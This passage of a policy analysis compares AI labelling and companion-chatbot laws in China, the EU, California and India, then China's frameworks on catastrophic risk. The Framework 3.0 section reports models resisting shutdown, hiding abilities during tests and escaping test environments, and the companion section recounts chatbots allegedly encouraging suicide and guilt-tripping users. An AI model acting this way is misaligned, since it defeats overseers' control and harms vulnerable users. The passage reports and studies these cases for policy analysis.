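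The service also writes a field called "AIGC" into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the video. The field holds the code 1, the service's name and a unique number for the video. It also has room for a platform's name and number, and for an optional digital signature that would reveal tampering.

The user then uploads the file to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Douyin described its process in an August 2026 notice on its first year under the measures. Its software reads the metadata and, if it finds the AI mark, suggests that the uploader declare the video as AI-generated, which the measures require anyway. Douyin displays a label with the video and adds its own details to the metadata. A file may contain only one such record, so if the video moves to another platform, that platform presumably replaces Douyin's details and leaves the generator's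 in place.

This works as long as the file stays intact. If a second user records the video from a phone screen and cuts the first two seconds, both the metadata and the visible label disappear. If that user declares the video as AI-generated when uploading it, viewers will still be told that it "may" be. Otherwise, it gets a label only if Douyin's software detects signs of AI generation. The measures forbid people to remove labels maliciously, but they don't specify how good a platform's detector has to be. A digital watermark embedded in the picture would be harder to lose, but the standard permits watermarks without requiring them.

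A service may also legally supply a video with no visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the service keeps a record for at least six months. This makes sense for a film studio, which wouldn't want a notice in the corner of every shot. Police can also use the record to find out who received the file.

### What the enforcement figures count

Chinese regulators publish large numbers about AI content, and most of them are not counts of missing labels.

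In February 2026, Chinese regulators announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action disclosed since the labels became compulsory. These figures come closest to a count of labelling violations alone, but according to TechNode (2026), the offences included fabricated stories and impersonation of public figures, which would have been illegal even with a label.

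In April 2026 the CAC shifted its enforcement from people who post AI content to companies that make the tools. TechNode (2026) reported that the regulator punished the video editor CapCut, the companion app Maoxiang and the generator Dreamina AI for failing to identify AI content properly. ByteDance owns all three. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists the penalties as inquiries, warnings, orders to fix the problem, and unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible. The labelling measures contain no fines of their own and leave punishment to older laws.

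The largest numbers come from a campaign against AI misuse that began the same month. The Cyberspace Administration of China listed missing labels among the first phase's targets, alongside models that companies had not filed, weak content filters and poisoned training data. By early July officials had removed over 6 million items and dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, but the agency did not break the figures down by offence.

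The figure of 5.61 million items comes from the second phase, in which officials also acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports the totals for the two phases separately. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Some of the 5.61 million items presumably lacked labels too, but officials were not looking for missing labels, so the figure is not evidence that the labelling measures work.

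A similar campaign ran from April to June 2025, before the measures took effect. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports the removal of more than 960,000 items. That campaign, too, targeted missing labels, so regulators could already punish unlabelled content under the earlier rules.

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) tightened the procedure for short videos, telling platforms to make labelling a compulsory step before posting. Uploaders choose from a list that includes AI-generated, fictional, reposted and marketing content, or state that no label is needed, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The CAC had first tried this on 12 platforms, and told all of them to check both new and old videos. The AI label is thus now part of a wider scheme about truthfulness. In the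 same month, 98,000 accounts were counted as penalised for leaving out news sources, AI labels or notices that a scene was staged, according to Li's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026) in *China Daily*.

### How much content carries a label

None of these figures shows what share of AI content in China has a label. Xinhua put the number of AI-generated audio and video clips made in 2025 at more than 2 billion, fourteen times as many as the year before. Half a million removals is tiny by comparison, which could mean either that almost everyone complies or that almost nobody gets caught. Douyin's notice describes its detection software, its prompts and a new category for complaints about missing labels, but doesn't say how many videos are labelled.

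Independent measurements exist for Western platforms. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using search terms linked to AI and to subjects such as elections and public health. Experts examined 500 of them. Only 33% of the posts they identified as deepfakes had a label from the platform, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

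The researchers also made test files with ten popular AI tools and uploaded those carrying standard hidden marks. The platforms labelled 61% of these, although software only had to read an existing mark. The platforms also commonly removed the marks after upload, so the next platform to receive the file would have no mark to read.

These results are poor but better than earlier ones. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in 2025 and found correct labels on 169. It repeated the test with more than 200 posts in early 2026. YouTube labelled about half of the uploads and Instagram 14%, according to a summary by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Audits differ in their samples and in what they count as AI content, so the trend is only rough.

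The same test would work on Douyin. China's system has the most detailed rules, but its practical effect will be the hardest to judge until someone runs that test. How well the system works matters because partial labelling can do harm. Some of the user studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that once people are used to seeing labels, they become more likely to believe misleading AI content that is unlabelled.

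### The EU, California and India

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it unless they are acting privately, which exempts many of the users who post deepfakes. The European Commission applied both duties from August 2, 2026 and gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

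The AI Act does not require social platforms to read the marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels as one way to do so. Even these platforms can choose how to reduce the risks, whereas China's measures set out an explicit procedure for every platform.

The European Commission included a duty to disclose deepfakes in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The requirement for machine-readable marks was added later, during negotiations between the European Parliament and national governments, who reached agreement in December 2023. In June that year, the Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová had publicly asked platforms to label AI content. The Future of Life Institute also lobbied on the Act, but mainly to get general-purpose models covered. It is harder to say who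 asked for the machine-readable marks, since much of the bargaining was private.

The drafting of the detailed guidance was more open. Independent experts wrote a code of practice on marking and labelling, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026 (Munch 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The law firm Reed Smith lists industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states among the participants. Those groups could include safety advocates, but the labelling duty was already law by then.

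State senator Josh Becker introduced California's AI Transparency Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 19, 2024, together with two laws against sexual deepfakes. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put hidden data in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. Text is exempt. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A second law, by assembly member Buffy Wicks, postponed the act's start from January to August 2, 2026. It also requires large platforms to detect hidden data and show it to users starting in January 2027, and requires camera makers to offer similar marks starting in 2028.

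Support for an earlier, stricter bill by Wicks, which failed in 2024, suggests who wanted labels in California. Its sponsor was the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project that the good-government group Common Cause ran out of worry about elections. OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft supported the bill after it was amended. In the same session, groups concerned with catastrophic risk put their main effort into SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass harm. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Newsom vetoed it ten days after signing the labelling law.

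A scandal much like China's led to India's rule. In November 2023 a video put the face of the actress Rashmika Mandanna on another woman's body. Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned about deepfakes that month, and the IT ministry began sending platforms advisories. Meanwhile, film stars asked the courts to protect their faces and voices, and petitioners asked the Delhi High Court to make the government act.

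The ministry published draft amendments to its IT Rules in October 2025 and final ones on February 10, 2026, which took effect ten days later. Services that generate realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label them prominently and embed permanent metadata where technically feasible. Large social platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and display a label. The amendments also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The ministry dropped a draft requirement that labels cover 10% of an image after technology companies objected.

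| | In force | Visible label | Hidden mark | Duty of social platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Since September 2025 | Required where content could mislead | Required | Read metadata, prompt uploaders, detect and label |
| India | Since February 2026 | Required on realistic media | Required where feasible | Ask uploaders, check and label |
| EU | Since August 2026, with four more months for older systems | Required on deepfakes | Required | Largest platforms must reduce risks, with labels as one option |
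| California | Since August 2026 | Companies must offer one | Required | Show hidden data from January 2027 |

South Korea and Vietnam also have labelling clauses. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws, reports that France and Romania are working on national ones.

### Why the laws look alike

Deepfake scandals are the most obvious shared cause of these labeling rules. The governments of China and India responded after a famous woman's face appeared on someone else's body, and California passed its law as part of a package on sexual deepfakes. The harm was easy to understand, the victims were well known, and no specialist had to persuade anyone that the technology worked.

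But deepfake scandals do not always lead to labeling rules. Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread across X in January 2024, and the US Congress responded the following year with a law that makes platforms remove such images on request. It has not passed a general requirement to label AI content. Visible harm made governments want to act on deepfakes, but it does not explain why so many of them chose labels.

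Copying explains part of the similarity between these rules. When China's 2025 measures came out, Jin Bo, deputy director of a research institute under China's police ministry, called labelling an international norm and cited the EU AI Act along with Australian, American and British proposals, according to Geopolitechs. He was defending a finished rule, so his remarks are better evidence that Chinese officials knew about the foreign efforts than that they were influenced by them. China's 2019 label cannot have come from the AI Act, which had not yet been proposed. California postponed its requirements to August 2, the day the EU's duties began, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. India's procedure of asking uploaders whether content is AI-generated and then checking their answers resembles China's more than anyone else's. If an Indian ministry did borrow from China, it would have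 had little reason to say so.

The technical details suggest less copying. China wrote its own format for hidden data, while Western companies mostly use one from an industry coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A video with only the Western mark lacks the "AIGC" field used in China's format, so a Chinese platform may have to treat it as merely suspected of being AI-generated.

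Lobbying may explain the choice of labels better than either. Tencent asked for tolerance rather than labels, but its report treated the technology as something to manage, not ban. OpenAI supported a labelling bill while it fought SB 1047. Indian companies objected more to the size of the label than to the principle. A label lets a company keep selling its product and costs far less than a test that the product might fail. When a government is under pressure to act on deepfakes, labels are the measure that industry resists least. Companies in different countries did not need to coordinate, since their interests were the same.

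Safety advocates have no documented part in China's labels. In India, the EU and California, the documented pressure for labels came mainly from politicians, ministries, courts, election campaigners and AI companies. Safety advocates were also concerned about deepfakes. In February 2024 Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed an open letter calling for criminal penalties and for developers to prevent harmful deepfakes, which are much stronger measures than the labels the governments chose.

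The labelling rules are better evidence than the registry, because they include Western democracies where the advocates were active and had other priorities. It is therefore very doubtful that California or the EU needed those advocates to get labels by 2026. The four cases should count for less than four, because the borrowing means they are not independent. Campaigners of another kind, including the advocacy group Common Cause in California, did matter in at least one case. China's experience doesn't show whether California would have extended its law to platforms without such groups.

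## Rules for AI companions in China and California

AI companions are chatbots that act as a user's friend, partner or relative over weeks or months. California's companion law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and China's measures followed on July 15. Both require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, remind some users to take a break, and respond when someone talks about suicide. People involved in both also pointed to the same American lawsuits. Companions are therefore a good test of whether a shocking incident is enough to produce a safeguard, whatever the political system and whoever is campaigning.

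### The cases that officials cited

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of romantic and sexual conversations with a chatbot on the platform Character.AI. He had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it had used addictive features to lure him in and that the chatbot had encouraged him to "come home" moments before he died.

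Californian legislators were also told about several other cases. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, describes an autistic 17-year-old in Texas whose chatbot allegedly encouraged him to harm himself. It also covers a Belgian father who died in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and Adam Raine, a teenager from Southern California whom ChatGPT had allegedly coached. Raine's case complicates the drafting of a companion law because ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot. Anger grew when a leaked copy of Meta's rules showed that the company let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

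Emotional dependence is harder to tie to a single event. Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison of the Chinese and American rules, cites a Harvard Business School study of what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. Many replied with guilt, emotional pressure or hints that the user would miss something. Xin also cites a survey by the research arm of Soul, a Chinese social app, in which nearly 40% of young people used AI for emotional company every day. (Soul has a commercial interest in that number.)

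China had no comparably famous case of its own. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) found that people in Chinese policy circles frequently cited Character.AI instead. When the CAC released its draft, an official commentary by Li Qiangzhi of the industry ministry's think tank mentioned the lawsuits against Character.AI and Italy's penalty against another companion app, Replika. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes the commentary and a translation of the draft. Xin discusses the Florida and Belgian deaths. In a law firm's commentary, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) read the final ban on content that encourages self-harm as a direct response to such tragedies around the world.

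With deepfakes, Chinese journalists had borrowed American research to explain a Chinese scandal. This time the scandal was American too.

### From the December draft to the April text

The CAC published its draft on December 27, 2025 and took comments until January 25. When the final text came out on April 10, 2026, the state planning commission, the ministries of industry and public security, and the market regulator had joined the CAC as signatories.

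The draft covered any AI service that simulates human personality, thinking and communication and engages in "emotional interaction" with people in China. Almost every chatbot can interact emotionally if a user is upset. The final text covers only services that offer *ongoing* emotional interaction. It also excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as they don't involve such interaction.

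Other changes also made the rules easier to comply with. The draft required companies to get a user's separate consent before training a model on any of their conversations. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final text requires it only for sensitive personal information. This still constrains companies, since people tell companions about their health and sex lives. The draft also required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide, but this requirement is missing from Latham & Watkins' account of the final text. Xin notes that the final text also dropped a ban on imitating an older user's relatives and a right for parents to have a child's chat history deleted.

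The final text is stricter than the draft in two ways. The draft let minors use emotional companions if a guardian agreed, but the final text bans virtual partners and virtual family members for everyone under 18. It also adds fines.

Nobody is on record as asking for the narrower scope. Chinese AI companies had a motive, because nearly all of them train on users' conversations by default. Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that the CAC would not impose such heavy duties on every chatbot, and named the consent rule as one likely to be softened. The economic ministries also had a motive, because the State Council had called in 2025 for faster development of companion AI, the product the CAC wanted to restrain. Either motive could explain the softer clauses, but neither explains the ban on virtual partners for minors, which took away customers the draft would have let companies keep.

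Outside critics may also have influenced the deletions. Jeremy Daum, a scholar whom Singer and Sheehan cite, warned that a stranger entering a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Geopolitechs described a 16-year-old losing years of conversations because a parent had emailed the company. Both objections match clauses that were later deleted, but a company would also have disliked those clauses because of their cost.

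Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft standards at TC260, had suggested a more technical test, under which an exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system detects the user's emotions, the result affects its answers, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". The CAC instead used the word "ongoing" and a list of exclusions to set the boundary. TC260 had already invited proposals for an accompanying standard, which could still include Hong's test.

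The word "ongoing" leaves a difficult case unresolved. Someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot every night may be having an ongoing emotional interaction with a product sold as a work assistant. Adam Raine's case suggests this gap matters. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also think the final definitions need improvement.

### The two laws side by side

The Californian column follows California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the enacted text.

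| | China's companion measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Simulates a person and offers ongoing emotional interaction | Can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions |
| What doesn't | Customer service, question answering, work, education and research tools | Customer service, business and research tools, some game characters and smart speakers |
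| Telling users it is AI | Required for everyone | Required for known minors, and where a reasonable person would be misled |
| Reminders | For every two hours of continuous use | Every three hours, for known minors |
| Signs of crisis | Calm the user, encourage seeking help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if life is at risk | Refer the user to a crisis line and publish the protocol |
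| Dependence | No excessive flattery, inducing addiction or obstructing exit | No equivalent |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives; a special mode with time limits and parental controls | Reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual encouragement |
| Older people | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt help | No equivalent |
| Outside checks | Safety assessment sent to the CAC's provincial office | Annual report on crisis referrals from July 2027 |
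| Enforcement | Warnings, suspension and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Injured users can sue |

The crisis clauses are the most similar, but they would work differently. If an adult tells his AI companion that he plans to kill himself, California requires the company to show him a crisis line and leaves the decision to call to him. In China the company must intervene and promptly contact the person he named when he registered. It has the same duty if he is about to suffer a major financial loss. China's approach might save someone who would never have called a crisis line. But it requires the company to monitor users' emotional state, and a user who dreads a call to his family may stop confiding in the app.

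A 15-year-old can't legally have a virtual girlfriend in China. California's SB 243 allows it if the company keeps her from seeing sexually explicit images and doesn't let the chatbot tell her to have sex. These protections apply only if the company knows that she is a minor, whereas the Chinese measures require companies to try to find out whether a user is a minor.

Every Chinese provider must carry out a safety assessment before launching an AI companion or adding one to an existing service. The provider must do another when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when new technology changes the service significantly. The assessment covers matters such as how the company recognises a crisis, how long people use the service and how old they are. App stores must check that the assessment exists before listing the app.

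Dong and Wang criticise the Chinese measures for defining vulnerable users by a single criterion and want them to consider mental state too. The measures do protect adults in a crisis, but the special provisions for minors and older people would not have covered the Belgian man, who was in his thirties. The measures don't mention foreign companies, and Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad. If that is right, they don't cover Character.AI, even though it helped prompt them.

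### Who pressed for SB 243

Senator Steve Padilla sponsored this bill himself, whereas interest groups sponsor many Californian bills. He introduced it on January 30, 2025, three months after Garcia filed her lawsuit, and cited the Florida death as a reason. Garcia appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings, according to Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. After Raine's story became public that August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about it.

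The early version of the bill was stricter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025), describes a ban on giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and on encouraging users to spend more time with the chatbot. The bill would also have required outside audits of each platform and reminders every three hours for adults as well as children.

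Paediatricians, psychiatrists and the child-safety group Common Sense Media supported that version. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) shows that by July the supporters also included Tech Oversight California and the election-focused project that had sponsored an earlier Californian labelling bill. None of the supporters is known mainly for work on catastrophic risk.

The opponents were trade associations and a civil-liberties group. TechNet, a technology lobby, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the definition would cover general-purpose chatbots and that the right to sue would punish companies for trivial glitches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected on free-speech grounds. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what adults could experience, and thought the crisis clause was too vague.

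By September 4, the bill no longer banned unpredictable rewards, required audits, or required three-hour reminders for adults. Xin links the removal of the anti-addiction clause to the foundation's opposition. That may be right, but the companies also opposed the clause, and a court had already blocked California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. The court's decision alone could have led a cautious senator to drop the clause.

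The changes led some groups to switch sides. Tech Oversight withdrew its support for SB 243, saying that the bill now gave parents "a false sense of protection". Together with Common Sense Media, it backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which did not become law. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had opposed SB 243, now supported it. TechNet still wanted a narrower definition and no private lawsuits. The legislature passed SB 243 by 33 to 3 and 59 to 1, and Governor Newsom signed it on October 13.

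SB 243 passed easily after two of its main supporters had given up on it. Child-safety groups were evidently not needed for the final vote, although they may have helped the bill get that far. Garcia is more likely to have been necessary, at least for a law in 2025. Her lawsuit made her son's conversations public and gave Padilla his central example. But the Texas family had also sued by December 2024, and Raine's death would probably have prompted a bill in 2026 if there had not been one already.

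Companies have since made further concessions. Character.AI and Google settled with the families who had sued them. In 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed on proposals for age checks, audits and limits on addictive features, which Senator Steve Padilla welcomed in *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*. Later that year the legislature passed Adam's Law, named after Raine, and sent it to the governor. According to Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, the bill would bring back independent audits and add risk assessments before release, time limits for children and notice to parents when a child is at imminent risk of self-harm. It would also make companies liable if they failed to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery of children. Most of these provisions have a counterpart in the Chinese measures.

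### Did the incidents produce the rules?

The crisis clauses are the best evidence that they did. China's earlier anti-addiction rules limited how long minors could play video games, and California's covered social media feeds. Suicide became central to both sets of companion rules after families accused chatbots of encouraging it.

The two approaches were also more alike at the start than they are now. Padilla's first bill and the CAC's draft both tried to stop companies from encouraging dependence, required reminders about use for adults as well as children, and required some outside check. The California bill then lost much of this because of lobbying and worries about the First Amendment. The CAC also made concessions, but it didn't have to convince a court that the state may restrict flattery. The incidents seem to have prompted similar first attempts, and the political systems seem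 to have determined how much of each survived.

However, the two cases are not independent, because China was reacting to incidents in America and its officials knew how Americans were responding. Newsom signed SB 243 about ten weeks before the CAC published its draft, and Li's commentary mentioned the laws in California and New York. Singer and Sheehan think the similarities "might not be a coincidence", since Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and adapt the parts they find useful. China's exclusions for customer service, work and research tools also look much like those in SB 243, which came first.

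TC260 listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in a voluntary framework in September 2025, a month before Newsom signed California's law, so the concern did not come from the finished law. But Padilla's bill had been public since January, so the dates don't rule out American influence on the framework.

Earlier rules in both places explain much of the rest. China already had time limits on games for minors, a ban on phones during school and a "minor mode" on mobile devices, which the CAC extended to companions under the same name. California has required some bots to disclose that they are not human since 2018, and it passed a children's design code in 2022. Given these precedents, either government might have regulated companions even if no one had died, though probably later and with less about suicide. American lawsuits don't explain China's provisions on older people.

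An incident isn't always enough to bring about rules. In March 2023, the Belgian man's widow told the press about his conversations, and media in other countries covered the case. California had no companion bill for almost two years afterwards, and China's generative AI measures, issued in July 2023, contained only a vague call to prevent addiction. The Florida case involved a child victim, a mother willing to testify and a lawsuit against a well-known company, and by then far more people were using AI companions.

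China's companion measures are good evidence that a government can act on such harms without Western safety advocates, but poor evidence that it can act without any campaigners, because the CAC may have relied on Garcia's work without ever meeting her. The pattern also depends on a harm that has already happened to someone whose family can describe it. Legislators do not yet have a case like that for AI-aided weapons or loss of control.

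## China's measures against catastrophic risk

Chinese institutions have written a good deal about AI-aided weapons and loss of control since 2024, though no death or lawsuit had forced them to address these risks. Almost none of this writing is binding, and all of it came after Chinese scientists had begun meeting regularly with Western safety advocates.

### Three versions of one framework

In September 2024, TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which pairs a list of risks with suggested countermeasures. The framework warns that AI could help people without expert knowledge make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. TC260's chatbot test, seven months earlier, had mentioned weapons and self-copying only in passing. Concordia AI noted in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the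 framework's "substantial treatment" of frontier risks, meaning risks from the most advanced models.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0, released in September 2025, as much more detailed than the first. TC260 now acknowledged that models learn about weapons during training and that terrorists might extract this knowledge, and it suggested that developers exclude such data. Against loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and said humans should keep the final decision. Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of models with downloadable weights. TC260 warned that criminals could retrain these models for malicious purposes and that a flaw in one model could spread to every product built on it. The only countermeasure it offered for these risks was to assess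 such flaws more carefully.

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026. It worked on the framework under the CAC's guidance with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's technical support centre, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI could help non-experts make them | Models learn about weapons in training, so developers should leave out the data | AI-related biological risk recognised |
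| Loss of control | Future systems might copy themselves and seize power | Human control heads the principles, with circuit breakers for emergencies | Models have already resisted shutdown and deceived testers, and may speed up their own improvement |
| Open models | No separate discussion | Flaws spread, and criminals can retrain models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't fix every copy |
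| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | Separate category and an appendix on managing them |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* treated loss of control as a future possibility in 2024, but version 3.0 (2026) describes it as having begun on a small scale. The new version cites unnamed industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. The shutdown case closely matches an experiment published in 2025 by Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. If that is the source, a Western safety group supplied evidence for an official Chinese document without having to lobby anyone in Beijing.

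The preface also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development. TC260 already sees signs of this. It asks whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. One of the framework's five principles is to keep AI "always under human control". The framework also proposes to "actively study" shared norms for catastrophic risks, but doesn't set any.

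TC260 is careful about open models. It points out that users can strip out their safeguards and that a developer can't repair copies it no longer holds. But it criticises closed models in the same paragraph, because outsiders can't easily audit safety rules that a company sets on its own. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, and have promoted them partly as tools that security teams can inspect and adapt for defence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes. A harsher passage would have hit Chinese industry hardest. (The same list of safety risks includes foreign export controls on chips, so *anquan* still covers a lot of ground.)

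Framework 3.0 is voluntary guidance, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), one of the framework's drafters described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In the same article, an official from the CAC's technical centre admitted that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' guardrails.

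TC260 can turn guidance into standards quickly. Four months after version 1.0 it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading AI risks. National standards plans also mention frontier risks explicitly. But the first standards China finalised were on labels. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies don't explicitly address frontier risks, and a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that autumn created no new duties for AI developers, according to *AI Safety in China*. Unlike the content rules, the passages on weapons have not yet become binding.

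### What the companies promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. They also agreed to publish their plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories (*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the US think tank SCSP, 2026).

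In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul commitments, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised measures including safety teams, adversarial testing and more openness about their models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that these commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones.

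The alliance had drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms years before, so it didn't need a foreign example to start making pledges. But without the Seoul commitments, it would have been much less likely to choose severe risks from frontier models as the subject in 2024.

Companies repeated the promises at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, by then the most famous of the original signatories, was not among them. Nobody has explained why, and the reason could be anything from a disagreement over the new wording to an administrative oversight.

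None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers reviewed their record in 2025, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the tests took place, which was one of the problems that public commitments were supposed to solve.

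Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for international security, reports that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have both recently spoken in public about AGI and the need for safety evaluation. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported on a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and restrictions on using Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. Commercial motives could explain some of this. For instance, a company that sells to foreign banks has a reason to show that its models won't help hackers.

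### Red lines and yellow lines

A frontier safety policy is a developer's plan for testing its strongest models for catastrophic risk and acting on the results. The closest Chinese equivalent of a Western company's policy is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets out a detailed process for any developer that wants to use it.

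It builds on what the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, under which capability and safety should advance at the same rate, following the 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Each type of risk has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable danger. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model with ordinary precautions. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and should restrict who can use the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

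Researchers at the two organisations then tested Chinese and foreign models. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or for conducting AI research without human control. Only some reasoning models reached the yellow line for copying themselves or strategically deceiving people, but most models crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers couldn't rule out that most models were past the yellow line in biology and chemistry, and said they would need to study in more detail how an attacker might use the models.

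These results covered models from mid-2025 and quickly became outdated. Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risk. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stopped improving. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

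This work shows clear Western influence. The Shanghai team ran its tests on Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the team's choice of risks and methods closely matched British and American work. Before then, Chinese evaluators had paid little attention to strategic deception or to AI that conducts research on its own. Concordia AI was another link to Western researchers.

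The framework is voluntary. If a DeepSeek model crossed the laboratory's red line, the laboratory could publish the result but couldn't stop the release.

### An institute to speak for China

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. China had no equivalent for over a year. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs that period from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

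The first public sign of interest in creating a Chinese AI safety institute reportedly came at a conference in Beijing in June 2024, where Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute raised the subject on a panel and several Chinese speakers were enthusiastic. A month later, the Third Plenum called for an AI safety oversight system, which some people took as a signal that the party leadership would support an institute. Several groups then tried to become the institute. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. That September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with the name of a national network.

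The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of institutions, launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies under the industry ministry. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, who had all taken part in the dialogues with Western scientists, did most to build it. Forming a coalition meant that the government did not have to choose between rival institutions.

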